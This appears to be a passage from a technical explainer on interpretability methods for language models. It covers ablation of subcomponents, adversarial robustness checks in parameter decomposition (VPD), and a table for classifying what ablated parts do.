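Besides revealing backups, ablating parts together shows how their effects combine, though the result can depend on the scale of measurement. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, removing one of the two bracket subcomponents lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The drop in probability from removing both is smaller than the sum of the separate drops (0.50 against 0.69), as though their effects overlapped. But the drop in log probability is about 20% larger than the sum, as though each partly compensated for the loss of the other. Researchers who claim redundancy should therefore report which scale they used.

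Two parts can also cancel. If one adds 5 to a direction and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does damage. A test that removes all supposedly unneeded parts at once would call both unimportant. VPD rules this out by requiring that a model work with its unneeded subcomponents removed in any combination, wholly or partly. It multiplies each subcomponent by a number *m*:

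$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Here *g* is the subcomponent's predicted causal importance, which sets the lowest value that *m* can take.

There are too many combinations to try them all, since just 20 unneeded subcomponents can be switched on or off in over a million ways. VPD therefore tries random combinations and also searches for the worst ones. This adversarial search starts with initial values of *m* and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction increases the error most.

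For "The princess lost her crown", Bushnaq and colleagues also found a circuit of six subcomponents. With everything else switched off, it gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they can't stop other parts of the model from making different words more likely. The circuit of 150 subcomponents kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of attack.

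Testing a model with most of its parts switched off can also miss parts that the full model needs. In the bracket example, removing the circuit's output subcomponents from its first attention layer lowered the full model's probability of closing the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the same removal left the probability near 1, so this test alone would have made the layer's contribution look unnecessary.

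VPD only partly meets its requirement. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A longer search can therefore find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal ruins the output.

This doesn't necessarily mean the decomposition is wrong. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some score at random. Their sum would typically be about 0.3 in either direction, which may be harmless. But an adversary who removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. Demanding complete robustness could therefore rule out a sensible decomposition because of noise that mostly cancels out in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the combinations people are likely to try in practice, but they don't know how strict the requirement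 should be.

### From results to verdicts

The table below collects these tests. Each conclusion holds only for the text and behaviours tested, and one part can fit two rows. The massive activations in Llama 2, for example, act as a constant bias but also set the scale in RMSNorm. Swapping a broadcast sink between inputs can show whether it carries a constant or information about the text.

| Verdict | Zero ablation | Mean ablation or swap | Normalisation frozen | Other text and named behaviours |
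|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | Large damage | Almost no effect | Damage from zeroing may remain | Zeroing harms many unrelated behaviours |
| Scale setter | Predictions become more or less certain | Same, if the scale varies with the text | Most of the effect disappears | Unrelated margins grow or shrink together |
| Idle | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Still no effect on other text or with likely partners removed |
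| Generic signal | Damage on many tokens | Damage, unless the activation is nearly constant | Most of the effect remains | One describable operation suffers in many kinds of text |
| Specific signal | Often small on average, large where the part matters | Same, and a well-chosen swap moves the answer towards the other input's | Most of the effect remains | One behaviour suffers far more than unrelated ones |
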